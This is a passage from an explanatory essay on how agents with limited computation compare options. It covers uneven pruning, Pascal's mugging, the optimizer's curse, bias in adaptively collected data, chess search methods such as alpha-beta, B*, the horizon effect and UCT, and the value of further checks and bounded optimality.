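Another commenter objected that a sufficiently rational agent would never have this problem, because of a theorem: E(X − Y) is positive exactly when E(X) is greater than E(Y). The theorem is correct, and it is the reason that the two methods agree when the calculation is complete. But it applies to expectations that come from a single set of beliefs. Alice's total is the expected value of X given her research, and Bob's is the expected value of Y given his. If v is the best estimate of a ton's value given all their research, then

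E(X | both) = 110v and E(Y | both) = 100v

and X wins. Whole-outcome evaluation therefore gives the right answer once it uses everything Alice and Bob know, including the fact that they were both estimating the same quantity.

Christiano concludes that estimating interventions separately is guaranteed to be the best method only if the estimates reflect all the available information, including whatever the agent would learn by trying other ways of making the estimate. It isn't enough for the agent to be well calibrated, so that things it considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. No computer program could fully meet this standard, because it would have to assign a probability of 1 to every mathematical theorem, including those nobody has proved.

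Neither separate estimates nor a head-to-head comparison is guaranteed to be more accurate. Christiano advises making the analysis of X as similar as possible to the analysis of Y, which can mean discarding good evidence. Suppose Alice has measured X's effect with a standard error of 5 tons, and Bob has only a rough model of Y's effect, with a standard error of 20 tons. If Alice switches to Bob's model so that their methods match, her standard error also rises to 20 tons. The switch makes the comparison more accurate only if the model's errors for the two interventions have a correlation above about 0.47.

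### Treating small differences as a wash

Christiano suggests that after breaking a comparison into parts, people might reduce the total error by concentrating on the most important parts and assuming that the others favor neither intervention. Side effects are easy to overlook at this step because they are not the purpose of either intervention.

Treating an effect as equal for both options can sometimes make a comparison more accurate. Suppose X and Y also affect local air quality. Before looking into it, Alice expects the difference between their effects to be zero, give or take $100, and the only estimate she can get has a typical error of $300. Using that estimate unadjusted would add an error of about $300 to the comparison, while ignoring air quality would add about $100.

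She could do slightly better by shrinking the estimate towards zero. The best weight for the estimate is 100² / (100² + 300²), or 0.1, which reduces the typical error to about $95. When commenters suggested dropping very noisy items, Christiano replied that shrinking them is more accurate, though he accepted that some are not worth estimating.

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reached a similar conclusion about tallying, a shortcut that counts how many clues favour each option and ignores how well each clue predicts. They proved that tallying is equivalent to holding a prior belief so strong that no data could change it. In all 20 datasets they tried, models that gave the data some weight predicted better. But Alice gains only $5 from shrinking, so she might reasonably skip air quality and spend the time on something else.

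Alice can safely ignore air quality because she expects the difference to be about zero, not because the estimate is noisy. Christiano mentions the common advice to ignore an estimate if its error bars are too big. In the model used by Rennert and colleagues, agricultural damage contributes $84 of the $185 value of a ton, with a range from −$23 to $263. That range includes zero, so someone following the advice might leave agriculture out and arrive at $101 a ton, which is enough to reverse the choice if X costs $1,200 more than Y. The model also leaves out other kinds of damage, such as lost biodiversity and conflict. Rennert and colleagues expect that including them would probably raise the value, so leaving out agriculture as well would probably add to the error instead of offsetting it.

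A rare harm, like the water company's 2% risk to the river, is the easiest kind of effect to wrongly treat as equal between two options. Suppose X replaces old boilers and Y insulates lofts, both at the same cost, and the new boilers have a 1% chance of causing a fire that does $200,000 of damage. Alice and Bob might leave safety out of the comparison because both interventions will probably be safe. At $100 a ton, X is then ahead by $1,000. But the risk of fire costs $2,000 on average, so Y is better by $1,000.

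As with the river, comparing full totals would not help if both totals left safety out. Alice and Bob can avoid the mistake by filling in a skipped item with their best guess at its average, even a rough one, instead of zero. If they think the chance of a fire is between 0.5% and 2%, the expected damage is between $1,000 and $4,000, and X doesn't come out ahead anywhere in that range.

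## Evidence gathered for one option more than the other: Pascal's mugging

Alice and Bob ignored the risk of fire, a remote consequence that only one of their interventions had. An agent can also make the opposite mistake, counting a remote consequence of one action while overlooking similar consequences of the other. The best-known example comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people unless the agent hands over five dollars.

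The stranger is almost certainly lying. But an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the small chance that the threat is real by the number of people who would die, and the stranger can make that number as large as they like.

### A promise without its counterpart

Yudkowsky's stranger names 3↑↑↑↑3. 3↑3 is 3 cubed, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still, yet it takes only six characters to write. In some formal theories of belief, a claim's probability halves for each extra binary digit in its shortest description. An extra arrow makes the description slightly longer and the stakes vastly larger, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability falls. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built on such a theory would let these tiny probabilities override everything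 else in its calculations.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later retold the story with a promise in place of the threat, and Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue his version. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and offers him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss in return. Pascal puts the chance of receiving them at one in 10 quadrillion, so the expected reward is

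10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days

If the wallet is worth half a day of bliss to Pascal, he should apparently hand it over. But a bystander asks what might happen if he refuses. Someone else in the alley might give him just as many days of bliss for turning the mugger down. That is absurd, but Pascal sees no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's story.

| What Pascal takes into account | Hand over the wallet | Keep it | Difference |
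|---|---|---|---|
| The wallet | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| The wallet and the mugger's promise | +99.5 | 0 | +99.5 |
| The wallet, the promise and its counterpart | +99.5 | +100 | −0.5 |

Uneven pruning causes the mistake in the middle row. Comparing totals leads to the same mistake as taking the difference, since both leave out the counterpart. Stopping early makes the mistake harder to notice, because Pascal, with a lead of 99.5 days, may feel sure that nothing else could matter. But if one stranger might bring 100 expected days, the next might too, and Pascal has no obvious point at which to stop looking.

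### Adding terms to one side

In 2013, a commenter on LessWrong drew a general lesson from the mugging. An agent that needs only the sign of a difference, as in Dmytry's proposal, can become more likely to get it wrong if it estimates one side more thoroughly. The commenter's example was the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

which adds up to about 0.693. Suppose the positive terms are effects that favour action A, the negative terms are effects that favour action B, and A costs 0.8 more than B. B is then better by 0.107, but an agent that adds up only some of the terms may not find this out:

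| Terms included | Sum | A's lead after its extra cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first term | 1.000 | +0.200 | A |
| The first four positive terms | 1.676 | +0.876 | A |
| The first four terms in order | 0.583 | −0.217 | B |
| All the terms | 0.693 | −0.107 | B |

Adding four positive terms takes more work than adding one and gives a worse estimate. A hundred positive terms would sum to about 3.28, and the total would grow without limit as more were added.

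Taking the terms in order works much better. Because they alternate in sign and keep shrinking, the terms after the fourth add between 0 and 1/5, the size of the fifth. The full sum must therefore lie between 0.583 and 0.783, which is below 0.8, so the agent can soundly stop after four terms and choose B. An agent that takes two positive terms for every negative one also includes every term eventually, but its sum converges to 1.04 and it chooses A. If the list of effects were finite, this agent would get the right answer at the end, though it might well stop before then.

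The commenter thought that sums end up lopsided because people work harder to find the terms that benefit them, or because some terms are easier to find. The commenter advised adding up the least biased sample of arguments, even if that meant leaving out some valid ones.

The series proves that extra calculation can make a choice worse, but not that it often does. It is also unusual because anyone can see which terms are missing. Someone making a real decision usually can't see what they have left out, and would correct the sum if they could.

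### Correcting evidence or discarding it

A similar argument came up in the comments on *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*. A commenter suggested discarding terms if their selection might depend on their value "to an unknown and potentially extreme extent". Christiano replied that everyone already agrees on adjusting for a known bias, and asked how an agent would know to discard a term if it didn't know the term was biased. The agent could be sceptical whenever there is a lot of room for bias, but Christiano saw that as part of making a well-calibrated estimate of expected value rather than an alternative to it.

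The commenter answered with the example of someone who would gain if you accepted their argument. The argument may be sound, but there may be many others on both sides, and this person had a reason to pick one that helped them. Another commenter added that even valid arguments provide almost no evidence if the speaker could have found some whether or not the conclusion was true.

Suppose a project has ten side effects, each equally likely, as far as the agent knows, to be worth +10 or −10. The expected total is 0. A promoter then shows the agent a side effect worth +10. If the promoter picked it at random, the expected total rises to 10. But if the promoter searched all ten for a good one, they would have found one in nearly every such project, because the chance that all ten are bad is only 1 in 1,024. The expected total is then 100/1,023, or about 0.1.

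If the agent knows that the promoter went looking for the side effect, it should count it as 0.1. Counting it as 10 would be off by 9.9, while discarding it would be off by only 0.1. So Christiano is right that correcting the evidence is best, and the commenter is right that discarding it can be almost as good and much easier.

Suppose instead that the agent thinks the promoter was equally likely to have picked at random or gone looking. After seeing a good side effect, the agent should think the promoter is about twice as likely to have gone looking as to have picked at random. The expected total is then 3.4, which is not close to either 10 or 0. So an unknown bias is no reason to discard evidence if the agent can say how likely the bias is. Often it can't, or it doesn't know how many side effects the promoter looked through. A rough guess may be good enough when the stakes are ordinary,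 but if a mugger can choose the stakes, a slightly wrong guess can outweigh everything else in the sum.

### Picking the highest estimate

An agent can also mislead itself without anyone trying to persuade it. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three options whose true values are all 0. The agent's estimates of them are independent, right on average and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, it expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing. With 30 such options, the highest estimate would average about 2.04.

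The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. If each option is worth 1 more than the next, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time, and its average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that average from 0.22 after finding an error in their simulation.

Evaluating differences doesn't remove the optimizer's curse. If two options are both worth 0 and their estimates have independent standard normal errors, the higher estimate averages 0.56 and exceeds the lower one by an average of 1.13, although the true difference is zero.

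In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician stresses that the optimizer expects too much from its decisions but doesn't make bad ones. This is true of Smith and Winkler's three options, whose estimates are equally noisy. But an agent that has studied one option more than another may also choose the worse option. Suppose A is worth 1 and the agent knows this exactly, while B is worth 0 and the agent's estimate of it has a standard deviation of 3. B will look better than A 37% of the time, and when it does, it will seem worth about 3.1 on average. B can look good because the agent has examined it less than A, whereas the mugger's option looks good because Pascal has examined it more than the alternative.

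Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what the agent believed beforehand, much as Alice shrank her noisy estimate of air quality. If options like these typically differ from 0 by about 1, the estimate of B gets a weight of 0.1, the same as hers. B would then need an estimate of 10 to tie with A, and an estimate that high would occur only about once in 2,300 tries.

Some answers to Pascal's mugging also rely on prior beliefs. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* describes a prior under which the chance that someone will have the power to affect 10ⁿ people is roughly 1 in 10ⁿ. If the mugger threatens a thousand times as many people, the probability falls by a factor of a thousand, so the larger threat is no more persuasive. This answer works whether the agent compares totals or differences.

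### Letting early results decide what to try next

Suppose a commuter can take either of two bus routes, and each is on time half the time. The commuter tries each route once. For the third trip, the commuter takes whichever route was on time, or route 1 if they did equally well. The two right-hand columns show the share of trips on which each route was on time, averaged over the possible results of the third trip:

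| First two trips | Chance | Third trip | Route 1's record | Route 2's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 1/4 | Route 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Only route 1 on time | 1/4 | Route 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Only route 2 on time | 1/4 | Route 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both late | 1/4 | Route 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.44 | 0.44 |

On average, both routes look worse than they are. If the first trip on a route goes well, the commuter is more likely to take it again, and the second trip tends to bring its record back towards 0.5. If the first trip goes badly, the commuter may never try the route again, so its record stays low. People who drop a plan because its first step looks bad risk the same mistake. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this bias occurs under any rule that favours options with better results so far, provided the rule meets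 a mild condition on how it treats the remaining options.

However, the commuter will probably care most about the route with the better record at the end. That record averages 0.69, so the same three trips make each route look too bad and the winner look too good. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, therefore thought that Nie and colleagues' title could mislead people who use such data. They showed that trying successful options more often pushes an option's average down, while choosing the option with the best results or stopping after a good result pushes it up. For example, if someone flips a fair coin until the first head, heads make up 69% of the flips on average.

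For an option fixed in advance, Shin and colleagues give the bias as

bias = −Cov(average, number of trials) / E(number of trials)

For route 1, the bias is −0.109 / 1.75, or about −0.06. Route 2 has the same bias, so it cancels when the commuter subtracts one record from the other. In general, only part of the bias cancels. If the routes were on time 80% and 60% of the time, their records would average 0.752 and 0.576, and the gap would shrink from 0.2 to 0.176.

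Collecting more data may not reduce the bias much. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, studied UCB1, a standard algorithm that picks the option with the best record after adding a bonus for options it has tried less. When several options tie for best, the bias relative to the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√log T, where T is the number of trials, so going from a thousand trials to a million removes less than a third of it. The bias matters much less when one option is clearly best. Exploring more would reduce the bias, but it would also mean choosing worse options more often.

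Statisticians have several corrections for this bias. Nie and colleagues discuss taking two observations each time, using one to decide what to try next and the other only for the estimate. This removes the bias but leaves half the data out of the estimate. Another correction, which *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes as standard, divides each observation by the chance of collecting it, so that an observation with a 10% chance counts ten times. This also removes the bias, but in Nie and colleagues' tests it made the mean squared error about two and a half to four times as large. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, adjust the weights to limit how much each observation adds to the variance. Weighting of this kind doesn't work for UCB1, because the algorithm doesn't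 choose at random.

Nie and colleagues' method adds random noise to the rule that produced the observed choices, then calculates how likely those choices were under it. In small tests, this left between 2% and 18% of the original bias and usually lowered the mean squared error too. The method requires knowing the rule, as an experimenter who designed it would. An agent listening to a promoter or a mugger generally doesn't know it, and would often do better to look for evidence that the other person had no part in choosing.

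### Pruning both actions in the same places

Christiano's advice to make the two analyses as similar as possible suggests a simple fix for uneven pruning, which is to ignore the same kinds of future for both actions. If Pascal ignores supernatural rewards for both actions, he keeps his wallet, however many days of bliss the mugger promises.

Hiller and Hasan defend this by adapting an old reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The reply is that for every god who rewards belief, there might be another who rewards disbelief. Similarly, for every strange reward that Pascal might get by paying, there might be an equally likely and equally large one for refusing. Pascal can ignore the rewards because of this symmetry, not because they are improbable.

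Yudkowsky had already noticed a problem with this reply. Although infinite rewards are easy to treat as equal, finite ones have to cancel almost exactly for the reply to work. If the reward for refusing is just 1% less likely than the mugger's, keeping the wallet is worth 99 days and handing it over is worth 99.5. If the mugger promises a thousand times as much, a 0.001% difference in likelihood is enough to make Pascal hand over his wallet.

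It is disputed whether there is any such gap. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might conceivably cause vast suffering in another world, but is just as likely to prevent it. Another replied that the mugger's threat is different, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan answer that someone with such powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the request is evidence against the mugger's story. That makes the promise less likely, but doesn't show that it is exactly as likely as a reward for refusing. A more modest case for ignoring both is that Pascal has no good way to tell which is more likely, and any estimate he made would be mostly noise.

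This solution fails when a consequence has no counterpart. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that Pascal might reasonably fear being knocked out, although the chance of it in any given quadrillionth of a second is tiny. If Pascal ignored every event below some fixed probability, he could ignore the whole danger by dividing the time finely enough. But stepping back makes a blow less likely at every moment, and standing still offers no matching protection, so Pascal should count the danger and step back. For similar reasons, he shouldn't ignore the small chance that driving his car will make climate change worse, since that is more likely than driving doing some good.

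Side effects often have no counterpart. Suppose a town can get its water from a new reservoir or a desalination plant, and the reservoir is ahead by 30 on everyday costs and benefits. The town also has some remote possibilities to consider:

| Remote possibility | Reservoir | Desalination plant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recession cuts demand | −40 | −40 | 0 |
| A war interrupts construction | −25 | −25 | 0 |
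| The dam bursts (0.1% × −100,000) | −100 | 0 | −100 |

If the town ignores all remote possibilities for both projects, it treats them identically but still makes the wrong choice, which is to build the reservoir. It can safely ignore the recession and the war, but not the dam, which makes the reservoir worse by 70 overall.

This is a particular problem for side effects because the actions an agent compares usually serve the same goal. Both projects supply water, so most of the benefits the town wants from one have counterparts in the other. Their side effects depend more on how each project works. A dam can burst, and a desalination plant must dispose of its leftover brine. Pruning both projects in the same places can therefore preserve the comparison of their benefits while removing the harms that differ between them.

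The town would do better to search both projects equally hard and keep whatever it finds, whether or not the other project has a counterpart. It could ask engineers to spend a week on each, looking for the worst that could happen. Pascal could do the same by asking what strange rewards he might get for refusing, as the bystander did. But equal effort won't always find an equal share of each project's harms. If dams have a long record of failures and the plant uses a new design, the engineers will probably find more wrong with the dam. As with the boiler fires, the town should then include its best guess at the harm from the plant's undiscovered faults.

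## Search programs that decide when to stop looking ahead

A week of engineering time per project is an arbitrary limit, and the town could not tell whether another day would have changed its choice. Chess programs face the same problem on every turn. A game can continue in far more ways than any computer can examine, so a program has to choose a move without examining most of them. Games are useful for studying this problem because researchers can search the same position again more thoroughly and see what the first search missed.

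### Skipping what cannot matter

Suppose White can play A or B, and a program looks two half-moves ahead (a half-move is one turn by one player). It scores each position it reaches, with higher scores for positions that are better for White. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest score among Black's replies:

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worth |
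|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Programmers call this calculation minimax. White should play A, but the program doesn't need all six scores to work that out. If it has already evaluated A and finds that reply 1 to B scores 2, then B is worth 2 at most. The remaining replies can't raise B's value, so the program can skip them.

This shortcut is alpha-beta pruning. Berliner and McConnell (1994) write in _B* Probability Based Search_ that a program only needs to refute an inferior move once. In a deeper tree, the program applies the same test at every level and skips only positions that one player could avoid by choosing something at least as good. It therefore finds the same best value as a full search to the same depth.

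The order in which the program tries moves affects only how much work it saves. If it had started with B, it would have needed all six scores, but it would still have chosen A. With 30 possible moves per turn, a full search six half-moves deep scores 729 million positions, while alpha-beta scores about 54,000 if it always tries the best move first.

Alpha-beta also computes only one of the totals in full. The program finds that A is worth 3 and B is worth at most 2, so it can choose A.

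This works because Black will pick the reply that is worst for White. When chance decides what follows, one bad result isn't enough to reject a move. _The *-Minimax Search Procedure for Trees Containing Chance Nodes_ (Ballard, 1983) extends alpha-beta to games with dice, where a move's value is the average of its possible results. Suppose move A is worth 3, move B leads to a coin toss, and no position scores more than 10. If heads scores 2, B could still average 6, so the program has to examine tails. If heads scores −8, B can average at most 1, so the program can skip tails. Skipping tails requires a limit on how high the unexamined result could score.

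### Stopping when one move is clearly best

Alpha-beta reduces the work of searching to a given depth, but someone still has to choose the depth. Berliner (1978), in _The B* Tree Search Algorithm_, proposed a search that ends by itself. His program, B*, gives each position an optimistic and a pessimistic score, and stops when one move's pessimistic score is at least as high as every other move's optimistic score. For example:

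| Move | Pessimistic score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 19 |
| B | 6 | 14 |
| C | 4 | 12 |

The program can't stop yet, because A might be worth only 10 and B as much as 14. It can search further ahead from A to try to raise A's pessimistic score to 14, or from B and C to try to lower their optimistic scores to 10. Berliner showed that ruling out the other actions can take less work than proving the leading one best, even though there are more of them.

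B* doesn't need to know the exact value of the best move to choose it. Berliner and McConnell give a position in which White can capture a queen with a pawn and every other move loses. The capture is the best move whether White goes on to win or draw, and their program chooses it after expanding a single position.

B* decides when to stop by comparing moves, but it does not evaluate the differences between them, so it can search longer than necessary. Suppose moves A and B both leave White's king exposed, which lowers the value of each by the same unknown amount, between 0 and 8. Without this penalty, A is worth 18 and B is worth 15. A's range is then 10 to 18 and B's is 7 to 15. The program keeps searching because the ranges overlap, even though A is better by 3 whatever the penalty is. If the program removed the shared penalty before setting its limits, it could stop immediately.

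The limits also have to be right, but in chess they are estimates. Berliner and McConnell note that a formula can easily miss a threat such as checkmate in two moves. They add that the ranges seldom separate completely in practice, so their later version uses probabilities and stops when a rival move is unlikely to turn out better. It therefore no longer guarantees the right move.

The later version also tests its choice before playing it. In the selection phase, it looks for ambitious moves for its own side and assumes straightforward replies. Once a move is ahead of the others, it starts a verification phase, looking for surprising replies to that move alone. If it finds one that makes the move worse than the runner-up, it returns to the selection phase.

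This search is uneven, but much less dangerous than Pascal's, because any move that replaces the favourite has to pass the same test before the program plays it. The extra scrutiny also goes where an error is most likely to matter, since the option with the highest estimate is often the one the agent has overestimated. Someone comparing two projects could likewise identify the one that seems better, then use the remaining time to look for harms that would reverse the choice.

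### Pushing a loss out of sight

Most early chess programs stopped searching at a fixed depth. This can cause a mistake that Berliner (1973) named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. His standard example, from *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), is a position in which Black's pawns are about to trap a bishop that White can't save.

The program looks three half-moves ahead, then follows any captures so that it doesn't stop in the middle of an exchange. If White retreats the bishop at once, Black advances a pawn to trap it, and the program finds that the bishop is lost. But White can first push a different pawn. Black takes that pawn, White retreats the bishop, and the three half-moves are over. Black's trapping move is not a capture, so the program doesn't consider it. Counting a pawn as 1 and a bishop as 3, the options compare like this:

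| | At the program's limit | A few moves later |
|---|---|---|
| Push the other pawn first | −1 | −4 |
| Retreat the bishop at once | −3 | −3 |
| Difference | +2 | −1 |

The program gives up a pawn and then loses the bishop anyway. Friedel (2020) explains in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* that it will try to "save" the bishop again on the next turn, this time by giving up a rook for a bishop. Berliner watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row, until a winning position became hopeless.

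The depth limit causes this mistake. Comparing totals gives the same answer as taking the difference, and the program searches both options to the same depth. But because the program picks the highest score, the limit biases it towards any move that pushes a loss past the limit, even if that move makes the position worse.

Berliner also described the opposite mistake, in which a program takes a small gain within its search limit when waiting would bring a larger one. In one of his positions, White can advance a pawn that is about to become a queen, and Black has to give up a knight to stop it. If White made two quiet bishop moves first, the pawn would be sure to become a queen, but a program that looks only three half-moves ahead would not reach that point in its search.

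Some programmers tried searching the most promising line two half-moves further. This exposed threats that were one move away, but not slower ones. Berliner suggested keeping a description of each serious threat and checking at the end of a line whether the threat was gone or only delayed. The same check would help outside chess. If an option appears to avoid a known harm, the agent can check whether it would remove the harm or only delay it.

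According to Friedel, computers now solve a similar old test position in a second or two. Faster computers can look further ahead, but they still have to stop somewhere. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, argues that an agent can still choose rationally if it estimates the value of everything beyond each point where it cuts the tree. The agent's choice is only as good as those estimates. Berliner's program went wrong because it counted a doomed bishop at its full value.

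### Traps that more searching can miss

Other programs look ahead by sampling. UCT, the best-known of these, plays out many continuations of a game, often with random moves, and averages the results. It applies the UCB1 rule at each position, so it returns most often to moves that have done well. UCT greatly improved computer Go but did poorly at chess. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) investigated why in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*.

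They concentrated on traps, which are moves that allow the opponent to force a quick win. A level-5 trap, for example, loses within five half-moves if the opponent plays correctly. The opponent may have to find three particular moves. With 30 moves to choose from each time, random play finds all three only once in 27,000 tries, so the average result of random games hardly reflects the danger.

Ramanujan and colleagues gave UCT about as many positions to examine as a full search needs to find the trap. On their scale, 1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss, so each trap should have scored about −1:

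| Trap | UCT's score for its best move | UCT's score for the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

These are single positions, but more searching didn't reliably help with the deeper traps. The researchers started UCT from the trap itself and let it examine ten times as many positions as a full search needed. It soon identified the level-3 trap, but its score for the level-5 trap stayed above −0.15, and it found the level-7 trap in only some runs. With the level-5 trap, UCT looked far enough ahead, spending nearly 70% of its time more than five half-moves deep, but it mostly searched in the wrong places.

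Such traps are fairly common in chess. The researchers found a shallow trap after 47 half-moves in about 12% of 200 grandmaster games. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), they also counted moves that lose a significant advantage, and 52% of 50 grandmaster games contained at least one move of either kind.

Sampling can still be a good method. When neither program had any knowledge of chess beyond the rules, UCT clearly beat minimax searches of similar size. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) also reports that in Breakthrough, a simpler board game, making the sample games slightly more sensible was enough to deal with traps, as was adding a solver, which records proven wins and losses instead of averaging them with other results.

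When chance decides what happens, the average is the right thing to estimate, but sampling can still miss a rare disaster. The town's dam had a 0.1% chance of bursting. If the town ran 1,000 random simulations, there would be a 37% chance that the dam survived all of them, in which case the reservoir would look like the better project. The town would do better to simulate a burst deliberately and weight the damage by the probability of a burst.

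### What one more check is worth

In iterative deepening, a program searches one half-move ahead, then two, then three, and keeps the best move from the last search it completed, so it doesn't have to fix a depth in advance. Iterative deepening is a simple anytime algorithm, since it has an answer ready whenever time runs out.

Some anytime algorithms are better for short searches and others for long ones. *Monte-Carlo Planning* (Feldman and Domshlak, 2013) compares UCT with BRUE, an algorithm whose expected loss from a wrong choice is guaranteed to shrink exponentially with time. UCT's loss shrinks more slowly in the long run, but UCT usually did better on planning problems that allowed one to ten seconds per step.

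Feldman and Domshlak also point out that the current decision only requires finding the best action, while the program needs values for later positions in the tree. This limits how much work differencing can save. The sign of the difference is enough to choose the current action, but finding the best reply further down doesn't give the position's value, which the program needs to compare it with positions that other actions lead to.

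With any algorithm, the agent has to decide how long to run it. Suppose A leads B by 9, as the chemical did when the water company stopped. One more check would use resources worth 0.5 and have a 10% chance of revealing a harm of 20, which would put A 11 behind B.

If the agent chooses A without checking, it does better than B by this much on average:

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−11) = 7

If it checks first, it can switch to B whenever it finds the harm, so its average advantage over always choosing B is

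0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1

The check is therefore worth 1.1, more than it costs, so the agent should make it. If the chance of harm is 4%, the check is worth 0.04 × 11 = 0.44, which is less than it costs, so the agent should skip it. The break-even chance of harm is about 4.5%.

| Chance of harm | Size of harm | A's lead if the harm exists | Value of the check | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | −11 | 1.10 | Yes |
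| 4% | 20 | −11 | 0.44 | No |
| 1% | 500 | −491 | 4.91 | Yes |
| 10% | 8 | +1 | 0 | No |

Under this rule, whether to check depends on a harm's size as well as its probability. A 1% chance of harm can justify a check if the harm is large enough, but even a 10% chance can't if the harm is too small to reverse the choice. The agent will still knowingly let some harms happen. Over 1,000 decisions with a 4% risk each, it would cause about 40 harms that it could have found. It accepts them because, by its own calculation, the checks would lose 500 and gain only 440.

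The value of the check depends heavily on how much the agent cares about the harm. Suppose the harm is a side effect that falls on other people, and the agent counts it at half its size. In the 10% case, A's lead would then be −1 instead of −11, and the value of the check would fall from 1.1 to 0.1, less than a tenth of what it was.

The agent's probabilities may also be wrong. If it puts the risk at 4% when it is really 10%, it will skip a check it should have made and miss the evidence that could have corrected its estimate.

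### Looking only one step ahead

This method can stop too soon because it evaluates each check separately. Suppose a harm of 20 happens only if two separate parts are both faulty, and each has a 30% chance of being faulty. If the agent checks one part and finds a fault, the chance of harm rises to 30%, but A is still ahead by 9 − 0.3 × 20 = 3. Neither check alone could change the choice, so each appears to have no value.

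Together, the two checks would find the harm 9% of the time and be worth 0.09 × 11 = 0.99. If each check reduces the payoff by 0.5 and the agent makes the second only when the first finds a fault, the average reduction is 0.65. This is less than 0.99, so the plan is worthwhile, but an agent that looks only one step ahead never starts it.

*Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) illustrates a related mistake with two rooms. One has two boxes of money and the other has five. You choose a room, then take one box. The rooms are equally good if you can't look inside the boxes, but if you can look after choosing a room, the one with five is better. If the amounts are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the best box averages $83 in that room and $67 in the other. An agent that ignored its later chance to look would value both rooms at $50.

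Actions that leave time to learn and change course are therefore worth more than they seem. In the example with a 10% risk, suppose the agent could undo A after discovering the harm, ending up only 3 worse off than with B. Choosing A without checking would then be worth 7.8 on average. A check would add only 0.3, less than the 0.5 it would use up, so the agent could reasonably skip it. If the agent couldn't undo A, it should check first.

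Looking one step ahead can also make an agent think for too long. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) describes Protos, an experimental system from around 1990 for urgent medical decisions. Protos calculates upper and lower limits on the probability of a disease and gradually narrows them. It recommends treatment if the probability is above a threshold. It can stop when both limits fall on the same side of the threshold, because more calculation won't change the recommendation. It also stops when another step no longer seems worth the delay.

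In one test, a patient had either heart failure, which requires removing fluid, or dangerously low blood volume, which requires adding it. Protos took 115 seconds to prove that treating heart failure was the better choice. When the researchers lowered the patient's blood pressure, which made delay more dangerous, Protos recommended the same treatment after 30 seconds, without proving it was better.

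But Horvitz and Rutledge found cases in which Protos kept calculating while the patient's expected utility fell. Delay changed the value of treatment, which moved the threshold, and the threshold sometimes stayed between the two limits as they narrowed. At every step, a little more calculation seemed worthwhile. For example, if each step is expected to add 0.6 to utility but the delay reduces it by 0.5, ten steps that don't settle the decision reduce utility by 5. In other cases, the estimated value of continuing fell to zero and later became positive again, so stopping at zero would have been too early. To address these problems, Horvitz and Rutledge had Protos look two or more steps ahead.

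Finding the best sequence of calculations can be harder than solving the original problem, and Sezener and Dayan note that the exact values are intractable. They instead make one of two simpler assumptions, either that the agent will learn nothing more before its later actions or that it will learn everything. The true value of an action lies between the two results.

### Judging the program instead of the decision

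Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, conclude that the usual standards of rationality are the wrong ones to aim for. No agent can always take the best action immediately, because thinking takes time. An agent that eventually finds the right answer may be useless, like a chess program that takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Working out the ideal amount of thought for each decision also takes time.

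They propose judging the whole program instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the situations it will face. This may justify checks that look wasteful on their own. Suppose half of an agent's decisions carry the 10% risk and half carry the 4% risk, and it costs 0.1 to find out which kind a decision is:

| Program | Average gain per decision |
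|---|---|
| Never checks | 0 |
| Always checks | 0.27 |
| Finds out the risk, then checks only if worthwhile | 0.20 |

The program that always checks does best, although half of its checks aren't worth making. The selective program would do better only if the penalty for finding out the risk were below 0.03. A rule such as "always check before doing something you can't undo" can therefore be sensible even if it is easy to find cases where the check wasn't worthwhile.

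Bounded optimality leaves the designer to decide which harms should count. If the designer's measure of success leaves out a side effect, the best program by that measure will spend no time looking for it. Bounded-optimal programs are also hard to find, though Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct them for a simple class of machines, using automated mail sorting as their example.

### Agents that ask, search or act

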